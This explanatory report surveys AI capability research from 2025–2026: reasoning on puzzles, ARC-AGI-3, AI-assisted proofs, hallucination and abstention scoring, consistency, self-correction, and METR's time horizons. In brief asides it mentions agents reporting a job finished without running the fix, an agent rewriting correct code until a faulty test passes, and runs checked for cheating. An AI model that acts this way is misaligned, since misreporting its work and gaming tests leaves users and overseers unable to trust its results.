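In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known case against reasoning models. They compared pairs of similar models with and without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 and V3, on puzzles they could make steadily larger by adding disks, checkers, blocks or passengers. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, using fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium ones, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays the collapse but that the same fundamental limits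 remain.

A reply soon followed. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the tests were at fault. Some of the puzzles had no solution, so no model could solve them, and some of the solvable ones required extremely long answers.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen. The same method works for any number of disks and fits in a few lines of code. A model that applies this method and gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve five disks 97% of the time, ten disks 36% of the time, and fifteen practically never. On a graph this would look like a collapse of reasoning, even though the model's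 method and its accuracy per move are the same at every size.

The reply is clearly right about the impossible puzzles. Its argument about output length is less convincing, because the Apple paper also reports that models began to write less reasoning close to the point of collapse, although they had plenty of tokens left. An output limit doesn't explain that. The reply suggests accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that generates the moves. This would separate understanding from execution, but the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could reproduce the program from memory.

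Later results have settled part of the dispute. The frontier models that Corrêa and colleagues tested wrote several valid plans of more than 200 steps without tools, and GPT-5 wrote one of 1,729 steps for an elevator problem. So the limits Apple found were specific to the models of early 2025. Failing on problems beyond a certain size is also weak evidence that a system can't reason, since Scorpion Maidu, a program built only to search for plans, failed on 16 of the 45 Blocksworld tasks.

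Whether this counts as real reasoning depends partly on the definition. The best models of 2026 can solve unfamiliar problems through steps that build on each other, which is enough under one definition. A stricter definition also requires that the wording of a problem make no difference, and the models come close to meeting it but don't yet. When the names in the tasks were replaced with random ones, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer.

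### ARC-AGI-3: working out the rules first

Blocksworld prompts state the rules and the goal, but ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, gives the player neither. It consists of turn-based games with abstract graphics, and the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the accompanying paper, explains that the test uses interactive games partly because earlier tests showed that even carefully built sets of fixed puzzles become vulnerable once developers train on similar material.

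The score depends on how many actions a player needs. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the original rule. For each level, the benchmark compares the AI with the second-best of ten people who were playing for the first time:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

An AI that needs 20 actions where the person needed 10 scores 25%. Only actions in the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight.

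People solved all 135 environments, while every frontier model scored below 1%. The squared penalty for extra actions exaggerates the models' failure only slightly. The foundation planned to stop an AI after five times the human number of actions, so any completed level would earn at least 4%. Under that rule, a model that scored 0.37% completed at most about a tenth of the levels, weighted by their share of the score.

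According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, Claude Opus 4.7's notes show that it learned within six steps of one game that one control rotates a container and another pours paint. It never concluded that it should line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5's notes show that it mistook a game about key combinations for the arcade game *Breakout*.

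The scores rose steeply within months. The table uses figures from The Decoder, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (March 2026) | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
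| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% or 81.2% | |

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives a figure of 79% for Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Faisal gives 81.2% in an account of the results the foundation announced on December 4.

In the standard setup, the model keeps any notes it chooses to write but loses its private reasoning after each action. The adapted setup uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve private reasoning between moves and compact long histories. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to learn during a game because the standard software discarded its reasoning and cut off the oldest part of its history.

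So memory largely explains the gap of 30 to 50 points between the columns. GPT-6 Astra's results at different reasoning settings support this. In the standard setup, it scored 17.5% with low reasoning effort and 62.7% with the maximum. In the adapted setup, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, so most of the improvement there probably came from a better record of the game so far.

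ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies, and holds that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The standard setup is fair for that purpose, but for testing planning, the adapted setup seems closer to what the human players had, since people don't forget their thoughts after every move.

In the adapted setup, Astra also needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median player who finished the level, which is an easier standard to beat than the second-best of ten. In a separate experiment, Astra could run code and wrote its own planning programs. For a maze with guards, it built a route finder, added the rules of combat, modelled the patrols, and wrote a script that compared its predictions with what happened. A model that can do this gets the strengths of a classical planner without a person having to describe the game to it.

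How far the skill extends beyond such games is less clear. Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public, and it scored almost four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with the model's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved far less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on that type of game, though the test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. ARC-AGI-3's games also have a definite solution, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas planning outside a computer rarely has either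 advantage.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

The longest chains of reasoning by AI are in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, this was the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

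By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about rules that use polynomials to move points. It states that if a certain quantity calculated from the polynomials' derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then other polynomials can reverse the rule. A mathematician can check a counterexample by calculating that quantity and showing that the rule moves two different points to the same point. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that this check takes very little time, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

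On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. He worked with Claude on the proof, which is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof as correct. No model could have produced a valid argument of that size just by imitating how proofs look, because the checkers reject any step that doesn't follow.

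Claude did not produce the proof alone. In the announcement, quoted at length in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes choosing which two ideas to combine and finding the right setting for them, after which Claude went far ahead. The ideas may also be new. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, contains many familiar ideas, but that his first impression of the full proof is that it is completely different. The mathematician James Maynard pointed out that no human yet fully understands the full proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

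These results are weak evidence of how often the models' reasoning goes wrong, because a checker can pick out one correct attempt among many failures. Claude tried more than 600 approaches in an unsuccessful attempt on the Riemann hypothesis that began in July, and OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow (Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me* gives both figures). If each of 10,000 independent attempts had a one in a thousand chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed, and a checker would find it. Without a checker, someone who picked an attempt at random would be wrong 99.9% of the time.

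Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything that can definitely be tested, which would include much of programming and engineering. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A system could draft 10,000 wedding plans, but no program can identify the one in which the guests get along, and the couple can try only one.

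## Accuracy, admitting ignorance and correcting mistakes

The third item on the 2023 list is better accuracy. The UK government wrote then that frontier models regularly made errors and could not check their own work. Accuracy in this sense involves four abilities, which don't always improve together. The first is being right. The second is calibration, which means that a model's confidence matches its results, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The third is consistency, which means giving the same right answer every time. The fourth is self-correction, which means finding and fixing one's own mistakes.

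A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and declines the rest can be more useful than one that answers 70% correctly and makes up answers to the other 30%, because the second model's user can't tell which answers are right.

### Why models make things up

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in autumn, when his birthday falls. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such answers first to pre-training and then to the way developers grade models.

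A model can learn spelling patterns from examples and apply them to new words, but it can't work out a person's birthday this way because birthdays follow no pattern. Pre-training still teaches it to write a date after "Adam Kalai was born on", because that is what people write. If it hasn't learned the right date, it spreads its probability over many dates and nearly always produces a wrong one, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

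To estimate how often a base model will get such facts wrong, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only ones of their species. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 20%. In the same way, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many others don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved an earlier version of this result, which didn't allow for questions or "I don't know" answers.

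A more general result compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors. Any language model can take this test if it accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \geq 2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is false, *m* is the share of test statements it sorts wrongly, |*V*|/|*E*| is the ratio of possible valid statements to possible errors, and *δ* measures miscalibration. Each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio is small, and pre-training tends to keep *δ* small. A model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly will therefore write falsehoods at least about 20% of the time.

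Some hallucinations have causes other than rarity in the training data. Models have often invented references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because it reads tokens such as "EEP" rather than letters. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

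Later training should teach a model to admit that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the work published in *Nature*, gives the example of SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer who chooses models by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

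### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy is to make wrong answers cost something. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering, which is more than 0 only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*):

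$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad p > t$$

At *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The 2025 paper says 2, an error that the *Nature* version corrects.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right therefore gains 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The penalty is 1 point at *t* = 0.5 and 9 points at *t* = 0.9.

Some school examinations have long had such penalties. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the question itself, and doing this in the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and decline to answer when the penalty is high, as a student does.

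On SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 declined to answer more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Changing the rewards in training has a clearer effect. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. The model had rarely declined to answer before, but after training it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure facts, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a science test. Most were questions it would otherwise have got wrong. The model could have earned the full reward by declining every question, but the researchers prevented this by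 also penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

### Objections to this account

Models give some wrong answers with confidence rather than as guesses. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points to models that repeat familiar human misconceptions. A model that has read a myth a thousand times may be 95% sure of it, and will then repeat it even if a wrong answer loses 9 points. Kalai and colleagues accept that errors in the training text cause some hallucinations, but their remedy works only on errors the model has some doubt about.

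*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on people's preferences, like benchmarks, rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. New benchmark rules alone therefore wouldn't solve the incentive problem. GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards, so some of the damage seems to happen in later training.

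*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the use of a stated penalty. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more, but the share fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models responded to the option to abstain but not to the penalty. They barely used the threshold even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, so poor estimates of their own accuracy can't be the whole explanation.

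These were small models that nobody had trained to follow such rules, and the four frontier models did respond to the penalty, though too weakly. Kalai and colleagues could fairly argue that developers would train for the skill if leaderboards measured it. But Moon trained one model at two thresholds and found that it didn't follow other thresholds consistently. He also applied the threshold outside the model, estimating each answer's chance of being right and discarding those below the cutoff. This guarantees that a higher threshold never produces more answers, but the estimates didn't transfer well between sets of questions. At a threshold of 0.75, a filter adjusted on one set did worse on another than simply instructing the model to answer or abstain.

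Users also rarely state how sure they want a model to be, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Someone asking about a lift's weight limit needs more certainty than someone asking what an acronym stands for, and outside a test the model has to infer how much certainty is needed.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. But a model that declines also misses some questions it would have got right. When Kalai and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 never to decline, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 37% to 46%. It had been declining about a third of the questions, so it could have got roughly a quarter of those right. Declining them was sensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if wrong answers do no harm.

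### Measuring hallucination

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. The benchmark comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and its first version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. At first, only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

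The current version has 3,000 questions, which models answer without searching the web. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial answers} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator leaves out the questions the model got right. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of the questions it didn't get right, not that half of its answers were false.

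This is why a model can answer more questions correctly and still have a high rate. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30. Its rate is 20 wrong answers out of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 40%. Suppose the next version correctly answers 20 of the questions the first declined, and its other responses stay the same. It now declines only 10, so the rate rises to 20/30, or 67%, although the number of errors is the same.

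The leading models differ in this way. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The other figures in the table are calculated from the definitions and rounded.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
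| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Fable answered more questions correctly, but Carbon was much better at declining to answer when it would have been wrong. Under the scoring rule above, Fable is the better choice if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. At a penalty of 3 points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

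Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but wasn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it got fewer than half the questions right. A low hallucination rate alone proves little, since MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on the older version of the questions (Artificial Analysis lists both versions).

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Sol almost never declined a question it couldn't answer, but Astra declined many of them without giving fewer right answers. These results date from September and use the older version of the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* warns that scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models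 score lower on it, so the rise in the best net score from 13 to 54 in a year probably understates the progress.

OpenAI's own hallucination rates for the same two models are 4.2% and 12.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI briefly changed them to 2% and 9.4% on launch day before restoring the original figures. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report gives barely any details of this test, not even the number of questions. Readers can conclude little from these rates without knowing the questions and the denominator.

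### Getting the same answer right every time

AA-AnalystAgent, also from Artificial Analysis, measures consistency. An agent that can write and run code answers 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, such as reports on health spending. It attempts each question five times, and the main score counts only the questions it gets right all five times.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* puts GPT-6.2 Astra first with 62.5%, or 50 questions out of 80. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, its chance *p* of success on a single attempt would satisfy

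$$p^5 = 0.625, \qquad p = 0.625^{1/5} \approx 0.91$$

But Inkling 2 Small has the highest single-attempt average of any model, at 71.3%, so Astra's can't be 91%. Under the two assumptions, an average of 71.3% would give a score of only 18% on all five attempts.

The questions clearly vary in difficulty. Astra always got 50 of them right, and it must have failed at least three-quarters of its attempts on the other 30 for its average to stay below 71.3%. Attempts at the same question also aren't independent, because one result is a good guide to the next. Each run starts afresh, but the weights, documents and question are the same, so a model that misreads a column heading once will probably misread it again.

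Two models can be right equally often but differ in consistency. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both averaged 64% per attempt, but Opus 5 solved 54% of the questions on all five attempts and Gemini solved 41%. Gemini solved 81% at least once, so on about 40% of the questions, whether a user got a right answer depended on chance. Users have to check every answer from a model that is only sometimes right, and checking is much of the work the agent was supposed to save. Occasional errors do even more damage in long tasks, because each step builds on earlier ones.

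Greater accuracy doesn't automatically bring consistency. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* lists agents whose accuracy on a set of general assistant tasks ranges from 20% to 75%, but whose scores for consistent outcomes all lie between 0.64 and 0.72. Consistency isn't always good, either, since a model can make the same mistake five times in a row.

### Checking and correcting

The simplest way for a model to correct itself is to reread its answer. This helps when checking an answer is easier than finding it, as with a sum or a list of requirements. It helps much less with a fact such as someone's birthday, because the model has no more information on the second reading than on the first.

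Even then, a model can often detect that it was guessing. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer every SimpleQA question twice, judge whether their two answers agreed, and decline to answer if they didn't. This works because a model that invents a date seldom invents the same one twice. The scores imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of all questions, while its right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9% and its right answers from 71% to 61%. Ordinary accuracy scores count the lost right answers but not the avoided errors, so they make the check look harmful. The check also can't catch a misconception that the model repeats every time.

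Correcting an answer is harder than withdrawing it. When an answer was compulsory, the models had to choose the better of their two attempts, and accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points. The choice is risky because a reviewer can also reject a right answer in favour of a wrong one. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, and the reviewer repairs a share *f* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones, accuracy changes by

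$$(1-a)f - as$$

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right. A reviewer that repairs 30% of the wrong answers and spoils 5% of the right ones fixes 3 and ruins 4.5, which is worse than no review. If only 50 answers were right, the same reviewer would fix 15 and ruin 2.5. So as a model's first answers improve, a reviewer with the same repair rate can spoil a smaller share of the right ones before review does more harm than good.

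Models often fail to reconsider their early conclusions. Artificial Analysis classified 1,567 failed attempts by ten leading models to answer its analyst questions. In 57% of them, the model had settled early on a wrong source or interpretation and defended it to the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped verification in 39% of its failures.

Running a test provides evidence from outside the model. It shows whether a program produces the expected total, however confident the model was. GPT-6 Astra did something similar in ARC-AGI-3 when it compared its predictions with what happened in the game. But tests can be wrong, as OpenAI found with some tests in SWE-bench Verified, and an agent that trusts a faulty test may rewrite correct code until the test passes.

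A second model can catch errors that the first misses, especially if it has a reference answer or a source document to check against. The model that marked answers for Moon had the correct answers, and it agreed with the final human-reviewed labels on 97% of a random sample. Without either, the second model depends on its own knowledge, which may contain the same myths because it comes from much the same text. Models may also favour work by related models, so Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies as judges in its test of office work.

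## Finishing long tasks without help

Autonomy and agency are fourth on the 2023 list. An agent that works alone for hours needs memory, planning and accuracy, but it also needs to keep going and to stop at the right moment.

### The agent loop, from AutoGPT onwards

Suppose a company asks an agent to find out why its monthly sales report shows the wrong total and to fix the error. The model first outputs a request to open the program that produces the report, and the scaffold adds the program's code to the context window. The model might then run the program on January's figures, find that the total is too high by exactly the amount of the refunds, and change the line that adds them, all without anyone approving these steps. The agent loop ends when the agent reaches a limit on time or tokens, or when the model reports that the job is finished, which it may do without having run the corrected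 program.

AutoGPT, a free program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released in March 2023, made this loop famous. The user typed in a goal, such as researching a market, and AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 for one command after another. It fits the list's example of autonomy, a system that prompts itself. But it often got stuck in repetition. For example, it would run a search, get nothing useful and then run almost the same search again.

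Agents easily repeat failed actions because the model chooses each action from what is in its context window, and a failed search adds very little to it. The same action therefore remains the most likely. Once earlier results have dropped out of a small window, the model has no record of having tried something. If they stay, the repeated commands form a pattern, and models learn to continue patterns in pre-training.

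The loop has hardly changed since then, but models' context windows now hold far more of the task's history, and reasoning models can think about a failure before they act again. Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks that take many tool calls. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps never reaches the goal and gets no reward, so training favours trying something else. Models have also become better at correcting their mistakes, at least when a tool shows them that something is wrong.

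### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of how much an AI agent can do without help comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the five-step method.

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a program can mark.
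2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.
3. An agent attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a flattened S, to the agent's successes and failures.
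5. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. These are the agent's 50% and 80% time horizons.

The curve can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,k(\ln t - \ln h)}} = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls. Because the curve uses the logarithm of the length, going from one minute to two counts as much as going from eight hours to sixteen. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

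A horizon of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, not that it can run for two hours. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person, partly because they look up less and often write a program in one go.

METR doesn't count a series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. AutoGPT would have been very bad at this kind of work.

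### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

Most of the figures below come from METR's January 2026 release of its current set of tasks.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
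| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (result from May 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in three years, doubling every four and a half months. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was measured at 12 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

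The reason for the warning is that the intervals for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview overlap almost completely, so the measurements can't establish which has the longer horizon. To locate a horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent solves and tasks that it fails, and it was running out of the second kind. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

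With so few long tasks, adding or removing one could have moved the result for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20, according to METR's Joel Becker (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). That result has since dropped to 12 hours, probably because METR fixed a mistake in its statistical model in March. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and older ones' by less. The figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 in the table predate the correction. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks as unreliable.

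Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a task that takes four working weeks would cost $8,000 or more. Lee doubts METR could find many experienced programmers willing to do this, because a good number would have to leave their jobs.

### Newer models and tasks without a pass mark

METR published a larger update in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

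In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it, so a design can apparently meet the bar without being useful. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on such work will remain hard to establish, because a person has to judge every answer and people disagree in their judgments.

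METR has also tried a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder describes in *METR introduces a new metric*. It is the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement, and the agent is the better buy only below it. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each allowed to spend up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, sped up the training by about 1% and 1.5%.

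This kind of test is less likely to run out of hard tasks, because a fast program can usually be made a little faster. But it covers only one project, which people had already optimised heavily, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain. METR (2026) used only five tasks to assess Opus 5.5 before its release, and one was a low-budget version of the speedrun.

### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

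In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of why agents do worse on longer tasks. Suppose that for every minute a task would take a person, the agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake. Its chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by *h*, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The model has only one unknown, the 50% horizon, and predicts all the others from it. To find the 80% horizon, set the chance of success to 0.8:

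$$t_{80} = h \log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.32\,h$$

METR publishes both horizons, so anyone can test this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for GPT-5, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives those for Opus 4.5. Both sets of figures come from METR's older set of 170 tasks, so they differ from the figures above.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon measured |
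|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | nearly 4 h | about 70 min |

All three measured horizons are shorter than predicted, and for the two Claude models the prediction is more than three times the measured value. Uncertainty about the 50% horizon is unlikely to explain the gap. Even if the true 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 were 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, the predicted 80% horizon would still be about 100 minutes.

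The most likely problem is the assumption that tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's time horizon. GPT-5 solved about a third of them every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

A single constant failure rate can't produce this pattern. With a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 would then have a 63% chance of solving a 90-minute task on one attempt, but only about a 6% chance of solving it on all six. The chance would be even lower for longer tasks. Yet GPT-5 solved a third of the tasks on every attempt.

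Differences between tasks also push the 80% horizon down. An agent could fail at one constant rate on tasks that suit it and at a higher constant rate on tasks that don't. If its chance of success halves with every 24 hours of task length on suitable tasks and with every hour on unsuitable ones, and the two kinds are equally common, its average success falls to 80% at about 41 minutes and to 50% at about 3.4 hours. Someone who saw only the average and assumed a single rate would multiply 3.4 hours by 0.32 and expect an 80% horizon of 66 minutes. The actual horizon is shorter because unsuitable tasks cause failures even when they are short, while suitable tasks keep the average up at longer lengths.

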